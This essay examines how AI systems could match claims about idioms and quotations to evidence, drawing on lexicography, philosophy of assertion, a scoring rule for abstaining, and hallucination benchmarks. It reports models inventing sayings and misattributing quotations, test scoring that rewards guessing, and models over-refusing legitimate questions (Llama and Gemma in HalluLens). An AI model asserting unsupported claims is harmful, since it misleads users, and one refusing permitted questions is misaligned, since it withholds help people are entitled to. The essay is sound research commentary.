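Machine-written text does more damage to word counts than to single examples of use that can be checked. In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a free collection of word frequencies, because text from language models had "polluted the data". The collection covered more than 40 languages, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. Speer doubted that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021, and gave ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" as an example.

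"Delve" and several other words that ChatGPT overuses have become more common in published writing. But the linguist Tom Juzek, quoted in Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, warns that it is very hard to show what caused the change. People may be picking the words up from chatbots, or chatbots may be writing more of the texts. This uncertainty matters a great deal for a claim that English speakers now say "delve" more often, though not for the claim that it is an English word.

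Speer's statement is too sweeping if it covers every kind of source. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds that about four-fifths of the increase in pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text comes from sites with few links to well-connected sites. Pages on the most central sites are the least likely to contain such text. The researchers combined several AI detectors and treated each as fallible. A lexicographer could therefore encounter less AI text by sticking to well-connected sites, but might miss some of the small sites where a local saying is most likely to appear.

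Machine-written pages can greatly weaken evidence even when nobody copies, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an established phrase has a 10% chance of appearing on a given site, and a phrase that nobody uses has a 2% chance. Finding the phrase there multiplies the odds that it is established by 5, as before. If machine-written pages add 8 percentage points to both chances, they become 18% and 10%, and a find multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, finds on three independent sites would then bring the probability to about 0.39, instead of the earlier 0.93. An old source such as Peumery's 1930 sentence avoids this problem, whatever its other weaknesses, because it predates language models.

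Another solution is to keep machine text in a separate collection. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) present two collections of text by language models, one English and one Czech, which they built to compare with traditional corpora. Linguists can use them to study how models write without mistaking that text for evidence of how people write.

### What dictionary makers accept

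Lexicographers disagree about how much of their work a model can do. The most confident claim is in the title of a 2023 work by Gilles-Maurice de Schryver and David Joffe, which announces the end of lexicography and adds that "ChatGPT Can Already Take over All of the Dictionary Maker's Tasks". The work is listed in the references of *Der Effizienz- und Intelligenzbegriff in der Lexikographie und kuenstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), a German paper on whether ChatGPT can imitate dictionary entries. San Martin and Trekker (2026) argue in *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* that AI should assist lexicographers without replacing them, and they worry about its effect on linguistic diversity. Poix and Shevchenko doubt that generating material for one-off words is worth the effort.

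Most of this is about who does the work, which is a separate question from what counts as evidence. A dictionary's evidence would still be good if a model drafted every definition from genuine citations, but it would be unreliable if a human editor filled the gaps with invented quotations.

On a sales page titled *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data*, Oxford Languages promises customers that its lexicographers start with "real language evidence" from selected corpora. Oxford has an obvious interest in telling AI companies that machine-made data are inferior, but it cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that rare patterns disappear first when models train repeatedly on AI-generated text. A regional idiom such as "had the radish" is one of these rare patterns, so its absence from machine-written text would be very weak evidence that people in Vermont don't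 use it.

The OED doesn't seem to have published a rule on whether a machine-written sentence can serve as a quotation. Wikipedia's editors adopted a stronger guideline against AI-generated text in 2026, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, pointed out that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause disruption on a scale no human editor could. A dictionary still needs its own rule about the sources it quotes, because Wikipedia's guideline is about what people may add to an encyclopedia.

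The OED's use of Twitter, now X, shows that informal online text can be acceptable evidence. David-Antoine Williams reports in the *International Journal of Lexicography* that the dictionary had over 5,200 quotations from the site at the start of 2026, including the earliest evidence for 213 words and senses. This is only about 0.15% of the dictionary's 3.5 million quotations, by Oxford University Press's count, but between 2018 and 2025 the site became the most important source for the dictionary's updates.

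Even a careless, unedited tweet has the parts of a citation. The Life of Words' *From “Awesomesauce” to “Unlike, v*, an earlier post by Williams, reproduces several OED quotations, each with the account name, the date and a reference to the dictionary's archive. A reader's comment on the post quotes the OED's reason for preferring Twitter to other social media, which was that users couldn't edit their posts, so editors could be sure of the wording and the date. Williams doubts that this was the whole reason, and notes that Twitter has since added an edit button.

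Some of his examples are also not fully independent. He illustrates "dotard" and words formed from it with five tweets from 2017 and 2018, posted soon after Kim Jong-un called Donald Trump a "mentally deranged U.S. dotard". The writers composed their own sentences, so the tweets are separate uses. But one news story probably prompted them all, so they are weaker evidence that the old word was in general circulation than five tweets from five ordinary years would be.

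In The Life of Words' *Published*, Williams warns against relying too much on a source that is so easy to search, and warns of "tweet decay", the steady disappearance of old posts. Automated accounts are another problem, because an account name and a date don't show that a person wrote the post. For some quotations, an editor can find out whether a person did. The OED's evidence for "long Covid" goes back to May 15, 2020, when Elisa Perego replied to someone who had asked about lasting symptoms and wrote that "the long covid is here, too". Perego was part of a community of patients who discussed the illness daily, and the term spread from there to Facebook and the press. She later co-wrote an article about how patients had made it.

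## How much evidence is enough to assert

Elisa Perego's tweet of May 2020 proves that somebody had used "long covid" by then. Anyone who cited it that evening as proof that English speakers call the illness "long covid" would have been guessing, though they would soon have been right. How much evidence a speaker needs depends on the claim, and an AI system can limit itself to claims its evidence supports.

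The following argument sets a standard for that choice. It is a synthesis of dictionary practice, the philosophy of assertion and research on hallucination:

1. A flat statement such as "this is a real saying" tells the hearer that the speaker has adequate grounds for it.
2. If the saying is rare, a model's recall alone is not adequate grounds.
3. An attestation that the system has located is adequate grounds.
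4. The system should therefore either locate an attestation or make a weaker claim.

The conclusion is slightly too strict, because a reliable report of an attestation should also be enough, as long as the system names the dictionary it is relying on. A system that has read the OED's entry for "au contraire" has good reason to call the expression real, even if it has never seen the texts in which the editors found it. Dictionaries can be wrong, as the entry for "dord" shows, but few people would ask for more evidence for "au contraire".

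### What a flat statement tells the hearer

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, describes talk as a cooperative activity with rules, which he calls maxims. One of them is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Hearers assume that speakers follow the maxims, so they infer more than the words state. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can infer that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, because otherwise the reply would not help.

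If a user asks what the invented saying "You can't lick a badger twice" means and the answer simply gives a meaning, it implies that the saying has one. Deleting the word "idiom" from Google's answer would not have removed that implication. Grice points out that speakers can cancel what their words would normally imply by adding a clause, and "I don't know this saying, but" would have done that here.

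Grice doesn't say how much evidence is adequate. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed a stricter rule. *Knowledge Norms*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives it as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p", where p is any statement. Williamson compares this rule to the rules of a game. Someone who breaks it is still making an assertion, but has no authority to make it.

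Ordinary conversation offers some support for the knowledge norm. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair reply to an assertion, even though the speaker never claimed to know anything. It also sounds absurd to say "'Had the radish' is a Vermont idiom, but I don't know whether it is", although both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore, who first discussed sentences like this, thought people who assert something imply that they know it.

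Other philosophers consider the knowledge norm too demanding. Smith (2022) sets out a more lenient rule, "One must: assert P only if one justifiably believes P". Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, also denies that knowledge is the norm. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that people sometimes assert things they don't know without deserving criticism, and proposes that a statement need only be reasonable to believe, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Her norm is the easiest to apply to a language model because it doesn't require deciding whether the model believes anything.

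Google's badger answer fails all of these standards, since Google had no evidence that anyone used the sentence as an idiom. The standards give different results when a well-supported claim turns out to be false. *The Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* called "justice delayed is justice denied" a late twentieth-century saying, and Shapiro later found it in an article from 1842. If the editors had searched everything available to them, they did nothing wrong under the justified-belief norm by printing the date, but they broke the knowledge norm with a good excuse.

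This disagreement makes little difference to what an AI system should do before it answers. The system can check whether a claim is true only by looking at evidence, so both norms require it to look. The norms differ more over what should happen once somebody finds a mistake. The philosopher Mona Simion observes that speakers typically take back an assertion when they discover it was mistaken, which is easier to explain if something was wrong with the assertion itself. A system that learns of the 1842 article should likewise withdraw the later date, however good its original evidence was.

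According to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's norm, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the authority a speaker needs depends partly on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably take for granted, such as what the hearers need to know and how good the available information is likely to be. The norm therefore allows for loose talk, and for users knowing that a chatbot's answers may be wrong. People in a pub don't expect a source for a proverb, but someone who types a phrase into a search engine can reasonably assume that the engine has searched for it and will report if nothing turned up. A general notice that AI answers may contain mistakes doesn't change this much, because it appears beside good and bad answers alike.

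### The price of a wrong answer

A model recalls facts least reliably when they appeared only once in its training data, as most rare quotations did. But a person can know from memory that "raining cats and dogs" is an English idiom, and a model with a good record on famous idioms is in much the same position. Making a system search for every common idiom would waste time.

Showing the evidence could even be counterproductive. Grice considers a speaker who is asked whether something is so and replies that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such-and-such. The hearer may wonder whether the speaker is really so sure, or conclude that the matter is controversial. Giving three dated quotations to show that "red herring" exists would have the same effect. Wiktionary avoids this by accepting clearly widespread use without a count.

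A system still has to decide which phrases it can vouch for from memory, and a scoring rule helps with that. Suppose a right assertion earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and saying nothing earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, then asserting earns 1 with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. On average, it earns:

p − c(1 − p)

This is better than silence when p is greater than c(1 − p). Adding cp to both sides gives p(1 + c) > c, so the system should assert only when:

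p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer (c = 1), the system needs a probability of being right above 0.5 before it asserts. If the penalty is 9 times the reward, the probability must be above 0.9, and if it is 99 times the reward, above 0.99.

Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule in 2025 for testing models, but started from the threshold instead of the penalty. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If c = t/(1 − t), then c/(1 + c) = t, so the two versions are equivalent. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where its formula gives 3.

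Most tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones, and nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". This effectively sets c at 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Letting the model search doesn't remove the incentive, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than "I don't know". Some school examinations have long handled this better. India's engineering entrance exam, for instance, has taken off marks for wrong answers, and candidates know the penalty in advance.

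For a similar reason, Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold. If the penalty is secret, a bold model does best when the penalty happens to be low, and a cautious one does best when it happens to be high. Stating the penalty lets one model do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers, which they call behavioural calibration. An examiner can check for this by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

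A model may not follow an instruction to answer only if it knows the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Training may help, but it has also been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) says that Wu and colleagues trained models with confidence thresholds in the prompt and reported that the models failed to learn different behaviour for different thresholds. The 2026 paper presents a new training method meant to teach a model to decide whether to answer based on the threshold it is given.

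The rule works only if p is the real chance of being right, which may differ greatly from how confident the answer sounds. A model that accepts 90% of real idioms and 5% of invented ones is reliable enough for c = 9 when half the phrases users ask about are real. But if only one in ten is real, as might happen during a craze for inventing sayings, its "yes" is right only 67% of the time, so it would need to search before answering.

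The rule can also be used to decide when a search is worthwhile. A perfect search would always reveal whether a phrase is real. If a system would otherwise have asserted the phrase from memory, the search would prevent all its mistakes and gain it c(1 − p) points on average. With c at 9 and a phrase that is 99.99% certain, the gain is 0.0009 points, too little to justify almost any search. At 95% the gain is 0.45 points, nearly half the value of a right answer. Real searches miss things, so these figures are upper limits.

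Choosing c is harder, because the harm from a mistake depends on what the user does next. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but that this varies too much between tasks and users to be practical. Grice made a related point about people, who often give information without knowing how the hearer will use it. Repeating a false Twain quotation at dinner does very little harm. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* had to pay $2,500, and a town that carves the Twain quotation on a monument might pay more. When the context shows that a system is drafting a legal brief, it should therefore use a much higher threshold than it would for small talk.

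### Very probable is not always enough

The scoring rule conflicts with the knowledge norm over lotteries. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) describes a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. Before the result is announced, it seems fine to say that a ticket is "probably a loser", or even that this is "all but certain", but not simply "It's a loser." Under the scoring rule, the flat statement would be acceptable unless the penalty for a mistake was about 20 million times the reward for a right answer.

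Shapiro's advice to assume that any Twain quotation is apocryphal rests on evidence about Twain quotations in general, just as the odds against a lottery ticket rest on the number of tickets sold. That evidence supports "Twain probably didn't say this", but a flat denial needs evidence about the particular line, such as an earlier author. Likewise, a model's 95% success rate on a given kind of phrase doesn't show whether a particular phrase is among the other 5%.

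A model can still rely on recall for common idioms. It accepts "raining cats and dogs" because its training text contained many uses of that exact phrase, so its answer depends on evidence about the phrase.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knows only the odds may say flatly that a lottery ticket lost. Lackey's norm permits the statement, so she has to explain why it sounds wrong. An AI system doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree, because it can add "probably". The scoring rule's threshold is best treated as a minimum. A system shouldn't make the claim at all below the threshold, and above it, the system should still say "probably" if its only evidence is a general success rate.

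### What one attestation is enough for

An AI that has located one recorded use of a phrase has enough evidence to assert that the phrase was used there, but not to assert what English speakers in general say.

*Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* argues that a speaker can clearly know something and still lack the authority to assert it. A system that has read a single dictionary entry for "had the radish" may be in this position. It can correctly report that the idiom is local to Vermont, but it couldn't say which Vermonters use it or whether they still do. Naming the dictionary solves most of the problem, because the user can then see how little evidence the system has.

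Another objection is that dictionaries devised their thresholds to decide what to print. Merriam-Webster calls a dictionary "a user's manual for communication", and Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion start from the idea that a term belongs if someone is likely to run across it and want to know what it means. The objection is right about the numbers, so an AI system has no reason to require three uses over a year before it calls a phrase real. But it should adopt dictionaries' idea of what counts as evidence, which is a dated use, in a source that others can check, by someone who wasn't copying. How many of these it needs depends on the claim and on how much harm a mistake would do.

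Wiktionary has different rules for some kinds of words. A brand name needs three independent citations spanning at least three years, from sources with no financial interest in the brand, and the passages must not identify the product. For terms that insult a person or group, the usual evidence is enough, but editors have only two weeks to produce it before someone may delete the entry. The policy doesn't explain these differences, but they make sense if printing a free advertisement or an invented slur is worse than printing an ordinary mistake.

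A standard based on written records could silence people whose languages have few of them if a system treated missing attestations as proof that a saying was invented. But calling a saying invented is also an assertion, so the same rule applies. If a mistake in either direction carries a penalty of 9, the system may call a saying real when the probability that it is real is above 0.9 and invented when that probability is below 0.1. Between those values, it should only report the evidence it has.

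If a Vermonter's report makes it 90% likely that "had the radish" is a real idiom, and a search that would find a real idiom half the time finds nothing, the probability falls only to 82%. The failed search is nowhere near enough to justify denying that the idiom exists. In a language with hardly any searchable text, it would lower the probability even less. The system could still say that a speaker from Vermont reports the idiom, which is true and gives the speaker credit.

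This standard is still somewhat unfair to languages with few recordings. A system following it will say "it's a proverb" less often about such a language than about English, even if the two have equally many proverbs. Recording more of the language's proverbs would help its speakers, but lowering the standard would not, because the system would then accept more inventions as their proverbs.

New slang seems to pose the opposite problem, because the evidence is plentiful but recent. Wiktionary's one-year span matters for claiming that a word has lasted, but not for claiming that people use it now. A system with a dozen independent posts from the autumn of 2014 could have said that people were using "on fleek", without predicting whether they still would in 2017. The answer should include the date, because the claim may stop being true.

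### Weakening a claim without hedging everything

A system that added "possibly" to every sentence would be useless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a speaker switches to "I think" or "probably", hearers take it as a retreat from the original claim. If the speaker always hedges, hearers learn nothing from it. Exact figures also have a drawback, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model announcing that it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

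It is often better to make a smaller claim and state it without hedging. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one would like to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than he needs, and he can infer that his companion doesn't know the town, but it is unhedged and may still help them plan the route. Similarly, someone asked who first said that justice delayed is justice denied could answer, "It appears in a Louisiana law journal of 1842."

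The scoring rule can take this option into account. Suppose a smaller claim that is certainly true earns h points, somewhere between 0 and 1. The system should then make the larger claim only if it would earn more than h on average, which requires:

p > (c + h) / (1 + c)

With c at 9 and h at 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.93. The more useful the smaller claim is, the more probable the larger one must be before the system asserts it. For a common idiom, p is well above both thresholds, so the system should simply say the idiom is real.

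A smaller claim can still mislead if it leaves too much out. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance. Both statements may be true, but the reader will conclude that the candidate is no good at philosophy. "Often credited to Mark Twain" is also true of the golf joke, but many readers will take it to mean that Twain probably said it. If the system has looked for a source and found none, it should say so.

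The table below combines these rules with the working practices of dictionary editors and quotation researchers. The wordings are examples, and one answer may need several of them.

| What the system has | Wording it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A use it has checked, with a source and date | "It appears in this source," with the date | Whether anyone else uses it |
| Independent uses by several people in one place | "People in Vermont use it to mean…" | Whether people elsewhere use it |
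| Many independent uses, or recall with a good record on common idioms | "It's a common English idiom" | Where it came from |
| A dictionary entry, but no uses | "This dictionary lists it as…" | What evidence the entry is based on |
| A report from one speaker | "A speaker from this area reports it" | How many others say it |
| The person's own text or a recording | "She wrote it in this letter" | Whether she was the first |
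| The oldest dated instance it could find | "The earliest use I found is from 1842" | Whether there are older ones |
| A popular attribution, and a search that found no original | "Often credited to Mark Twain, but no source found" | Whether he said it |
| Dates that rule out the story | "Churchill can't have said this in Parliament in 1960" | Whether he said it elsewhere |
| No search, and no recall of the phrase | "I don't recognise this phrase, but the words suggest…" | Whether it exists |
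| A search that found nothing | "I found no record in these collections," with their names and the wordings tried | Whether it exists in speech or in other collections |

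## Using attestation rules to test AI systems

A developer can tell a system to match its wording to its evidence, but needs a test to find out whether it does. The test needs phrases whose status someone has already established, and establishing that status is harder than writing the questions. Published tests mostly have sensible questions, but their labels, the answers recorded as correct, are weak.

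*FFE-Hallu*, the Persian test of January 2026, comes closest to the badger question. It has 600 items in three equal sets. In one set, a model reads a meaning and has to supply the saying that expresses it. In another, it judges whether an invented saying is real, and in the last it looks for a Persian equivalent of an English idiom. The researchers tested six models from 2025 and asked about each invented saying in two ways. The table shows how many of the 200 inventions each model accepted as real, and how often it made up a saying when it had only a meaning to go on:

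| Model | Accepted when asked "Is it fake?" | Accepted when asked "Is it real?" | Average accepted | Made up a saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 20.75% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 33.25% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 61.75% | 15.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 83.25% | 39.5% |

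Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted most of the invented sayings, yet it made up fewer sayings than any other model. Qwen3-235B rejected about four in five of the invented sayings, but made up a saying for most of the meanings and for 94% of the English idioms. A model that judges phrases well may therefore still invent them, so a test has to cover both.

### How the question changes the answer

The questions "Is it real?" and "Is it fake?" ask for the same judgement, but DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the 200 invented sayings when asked the first and 63% when asked the second. Its two judgements differed for 123 sayings. Together, these figures imply that it answered "no" to both questions for 121 sayings, calling them neither real nor fake.

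An appendix to the paper swaps the headings of the two questions. The mistake is probably in the appendix, because the main text describes the results the other way round more than once. If the main text is wrong instead, DeepSeek-V3 answered "yes" to both questions. The averages are the same either way.

Asking both questions exposes a model that always gives the same answer. If it always answered "no", it would accept every invented saying under one wording and none under the other, for an average of 50%. But a model that labeled every saying as invented would get a perfect score, because the detection set contains no real sayings. The researchers had 200 real sayings in another set and could have mixed them in.

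The idea for the detection set came from a test of invented names in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). *HalluLens* measured how often models accepted invented names and how often they refused to answer a separate set of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-405B accepted only 6.88% of invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products, the best result of 13 models, but it also refused 56.77% of the Wikipedia questions. GPT-4o accepted 42.31% of the invented names but refused only 4.13% of the Wikipedia questions. Llama's good result on the invented names therefore comes partly from a general reluctance to answer. Gemma models refused every question about an invented medicine, but only because they wouldn't discuss real medicines either.

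(The reference list in *FFE-Hallu* gives HalluLens a date of 2023, a different subtitle and four co-authors who did not write it. Test-makers should check their references as carefully as their items.)

Refusals also complicate the results for newer models. *FFE-Hallu* covers none of the models that have replaced its six, so the evidence has to come from tests of other kinds of invention. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often five newer models recommend software packages that don't exist. Of the five, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it mentioned (5.02%), but the lowest share of answers containing one (2.15%). The second figure counts refusals as answers without errors, and the model refused 31.51% of the prompts. Among the prompts it answered, the rate was about 3.1%.

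The badger question asked what the saying meant, rather than whether it was real, and that wording can make a model much more likely to accept an invention. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built 62,411 English terms and names from pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and tested six fairly small models on all of them. The models treated 16.2% of the inventions as real when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. On a sample of about 1,000 invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 2.8% to 35%, but for invented names of events, works and places, it was about 29% with either question.

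Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often decline to explain an invented term, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect the same habit to make chatbots reject real terms in languages with less material online. Few tests cover such languages. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) looks at Irish, where the smaller version of GPT-4o translated the engineering term "bending moments" as "laigeas", which looks like an Irish word but doesn't mean anything. The larger version coined three correctly formed words for things that had no official Irish term. A human translator might have done the same, so a fair test would check whether the system told the reader that the word was new.

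### Who decides that a phrase is invented

For *FFE-Hallu*, two native Persian speakers with expertise in figurative language confirmed that the invented sayings don't appear in dictionaries or natural use. A third person helped settle disagreements. Their review is much better than asking a model, but the paper doesn't list the dictionaries or describe any searches. The two experts could have missed a saying from a region neither knew, as two experts from Ohio might miss "had the radish".

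The risk is probably greatest for the half of the set that GPT-4o wrote. The researchers had it imitate the structure of Persian proverbs or build sayings around familiar elements of the culture, and then reviewed the results. The more closely an invented saying follows a popular pattern, the more likely it seems that somebody has already said it.

AI judges are a poor substitute for the native speakers. In the other two sets, the models produced sayings, and people sorted these into right answers, real sayings with the wrong meaning, and inventions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the same sayings using web search. Their labels matched the human labels in 58% to 79% of cases, depending on the judge and on which model had produced the sayings, while two human annotators agreed with each other in 83.5% to 96% of cases.

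As a judge, GPT-4.1 often labelled invented sayings as real ones with the wrong meaning. People had labelled 94% of Qwen3-235B's translations as inventions, so labelling every translation an invention would have matched their labels 94% of the time. GPT-4.1's labels matched theirs only 59% of the time.

Checking a database is more consistent than asking two people, but the result depends on what the database covers. Bang and colleagues made new species names by recombining real ones, then checked them against a taxonomic database with more than 145,000 records. Biologists have named well over a million species, so a name missing from the database may still belong to a real species. Bang and colleagues checked invented medicines against a list of 250,000 drugs, which is probably closer to complete. They checked invented businesses, events and products with a web search.

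Jung and Gonen searched for each term in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and kept only the terms with no exact match in any of four capitalisation styles. This is the easiest of these methods to repeat, because anyone can run the same search on the same collection. They concede that the search may miss terms that exist, including any coined after the collection ends in 2023.

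A phrase can be absent from a huge collection of text and still be good English. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is an invented medical term, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a real skin condition, so a doctor could use the phrase and colleagues would understand it. A model that explains the phrase from its parts hasn't obviously made a mistake, unless it also presents the phrase as an established diagnosis.

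*GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references, suggests how often such labels are wrong. The researchers checked by hand 400 references that their program had verified and 400 that it had not. All of the first 400 were real, but so were 8 of the second 400. Three of these were poorly indexed, four weren't papers, and one was from outside the study's field. An error rate of 2% is quite low, but all the errors were false rejections, as expected when the label depends on a failed search.

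*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) used a model to check whether the topics of made-up encyclopedia articles were real. The researchers needed the articles to train other models on, so that they could test methods of tracing an answer to its source document. Three models wrote the articles. A model then read each title and answered, in one word, "Yes" if the topic was real or "No" if it was made up. It was not instructed to search. The researchers threw out the articles that got a "Yes" and ended up with 3,537.

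For that purpose, the filter is reasonable. A wrong "Yes" from the model removes an article the researchers could have used, and a wrong "No" leaves in an article about something real, which does little harm among thousands. In a test of existence claims, a wrong "No" would be much worse, because it would label an obscure but real item as fake. If the model had never encountered "had the radish", it would label the phrase as invented, and the test would then mark down any system that correctly said it was real.

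### Quotations with a name but no source

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who wrote each quotation in a test called AttriBench, which has two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each. On the set with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author for only about 25% to 27% of quotations. The researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could and gave the models nothing to consult, so these figures measure recall. When the researchers put the quotation and its author in the prompt, the models were nearly always right.

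The wrong answers are more worrying than the low scores. GPT-5.1 was right about 26.7% of the quotations and gave no name for about 13%, so it must have named the wrong person for about 60%. If each right name gained a point and each wrong one lost a point, GPT-5.1 would have scored higher by giving no names.

Both GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored about 10 percentage points higher on quotations by white men than on those by any other group. Berman and colleagues had matched the quoted authors for fame, measured by the number of Google results for their names, so fame is unlikely to explain the gap. When the prompt asked only for the context of the quotation, GPT-5.1 left out the author for 47.1% of the quotations by white men and 63.9% of those by Black women.

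These results depend on the test's attributions being correct. AttriBench's quotations come from JSTET, a corpus of 500,000 quotations from a 2018 paper about suggesting quotations for images. The researchers cleaned up the names, removed organisations and duplicates, and kept quotations of 5 to 30 words. They don't describe any step to find the speech or book in which the author used the words. Each AttriBench label therefore gives a quotation and a name but no source. Wikiquote would list it under "Unsourced", and Fred Shapiro would treat the attribution as something still to be checked.

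The researchers discarded any quotation that the corpus listed under more than one author. This removes some disputed lines, but it can't catch an error that everyone shares. For example, "Golf is a good walk spoiled" would be removed if the corpus credited it to both Mark Twain and Gladstone, but it would stay in with the wrong author if the corpus credited only Twain.

They also checked 200 quotations by hand and found two wrong attributions. That suggests an error rate of 1%, though allowing for chance it could be between about 0.1% and 3.6%. The paper doesn't say what they checked the quotations against. If they used other quotation websites, they would have missed any mistake that those sites had copied from one another. The quotations were widely repeated online. In a sample of 3,188 of them, a typical one had more than 30 Google results containing both the full text and the author's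 name.

Wrong labels can't account for most of the poor scores. Even if a tenth of the labels were wrong, and GPT-5.1 had named the true author in each of those cases, its score would rise only to about 37%. Wrong labels matter more for commonly misattributed quotations, because a model loses a point for naming the true author and gains one for repeating the popular mistake. AttriBench is a reasonable test of whether models know who is usually credited with a line, but it doesn't test whether that credit is right, which is what a quotation researcher wants to know.

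### A test with an evidence file for every item

A better test would begin with the evidence. The design proposed here uses six kinds of item, and each item comes with a file that lets a stranger check its label:

| Kind of item | Example | What the file contains | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | "Raining cats and dogs" | Independent, dated uses from many places | Calls it a common idiom, without needing a search |
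| Rare | "Had the radish" | A dictionary entry, and uses by several Vermonters | Calls it a Vermont idiom and names a source |
| New | A phrase that spread after the model's training ended | Dated posts by people with no connection to one another | Says that people are using it, and gives a date |
| Misattributed | The golf joke, credited to Twain | The 1897 column, and the first known credit to Twain, from 1948 | Says that the joke is real but nobody has traced it to Twain |
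| Altered | "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy" | Uses of the real Persian proverb, which prefers the wise enemy, and a search for the altered one | Gives the real wording |
| Invented | A saying written for the test | Who wrote it and when, and a search log | Reports finding no record, and offers a meaning only as a guess |

The file for a real phrase would contain each quotation and its source, as a dictionary editor's slip does, along with an image of the page. It would also explain why each passage counts as a use and whether any of the writers could have copied another. The file for an invented or altered phrase would contain a search log listing the collections searched, the wordings tried and the date, much as Monticello's entry on "eternal vigilance" does.

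The test-makers can estimate how often their searches find real sayings by running them on the rare items too. Suppose the searches find 45 of 50 rare sayings, or 90%, and one in twenty newly written sayings matches a real one. After an empty search, the chance that a newly written saying is real falls from 5% to about 0.5%, so a set of 200 would contain about one real saying wrongly labelled as invented. If the searches find only half of the rare sayings, as they might in a language with few digitised books, the set would contain about five. The one in twenty is a guess, but the test-makers could at least publish it with the search results.

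The invented items also need to resemble the inventions that people actually meet. On CiteAudit, a set of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references, GPT-5.2 scored 96% on fakes generated for the test and 33% on real-world cases, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The scores count both missed fakes and false alarms. A test of sayings should therefore include some that AI systems have produced by accident. In a good example from *FFE-Hallu*, a model changed "strictness" to "beating" in the Persian poet Saadi's line that a teacher's strictness is better than a father's love.

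The system would have to answer several questions about each phrase, including whether it is real, whether somebody made it up, and what it means. A separate part of the test would require the system to supply a saying for a given meaning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B performed very differently on that task.

A test for systems that search would also need some misleading pages. Li and colleagues made pages called anti-documents, which keep an article's topic and most of its wording but omit or change the facts that answer the question. For the badger saying, a page about badger baiting or a news story that mentions the saying without using it would serve the same purpose. A system that cites either page as evidence of an idiom has failed, even if it quotes the page accurately.

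The invented sayings, unlike the badger sentence, must stay unpublished until the test is over. Bang and colleagues generate new names for every test. Doing the same with sayings would be slow because each one needs a search log, but the test's makers could prepare a large stock and retire each batch after use. Common and rare items can stay in use longer if their files are kept offline, so that a system can't look up the labels.

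All this makes the test a lot of work to build. AttriBench could cover thousands of quotations because it reused existing labels, whereas a test with evidence files might cover only a few hundred. The smaller test still seems better, because people can check its labels rather than take them on trust.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Consider a test of 50 real and 50 invented phrases. Model A accepts everything and Model B rejects everything. Model C is right about 45 of each. Model D is like C but says that it can't tell for ten doubtful phrases, five of each kind, and so avoids six of C's ten mistakes at the cost of four right answers. The last column gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off 9 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I can't tell", which suits a system that should assert only what is at least 90% likely:

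| Model | False acceptances | False rejections | Right answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
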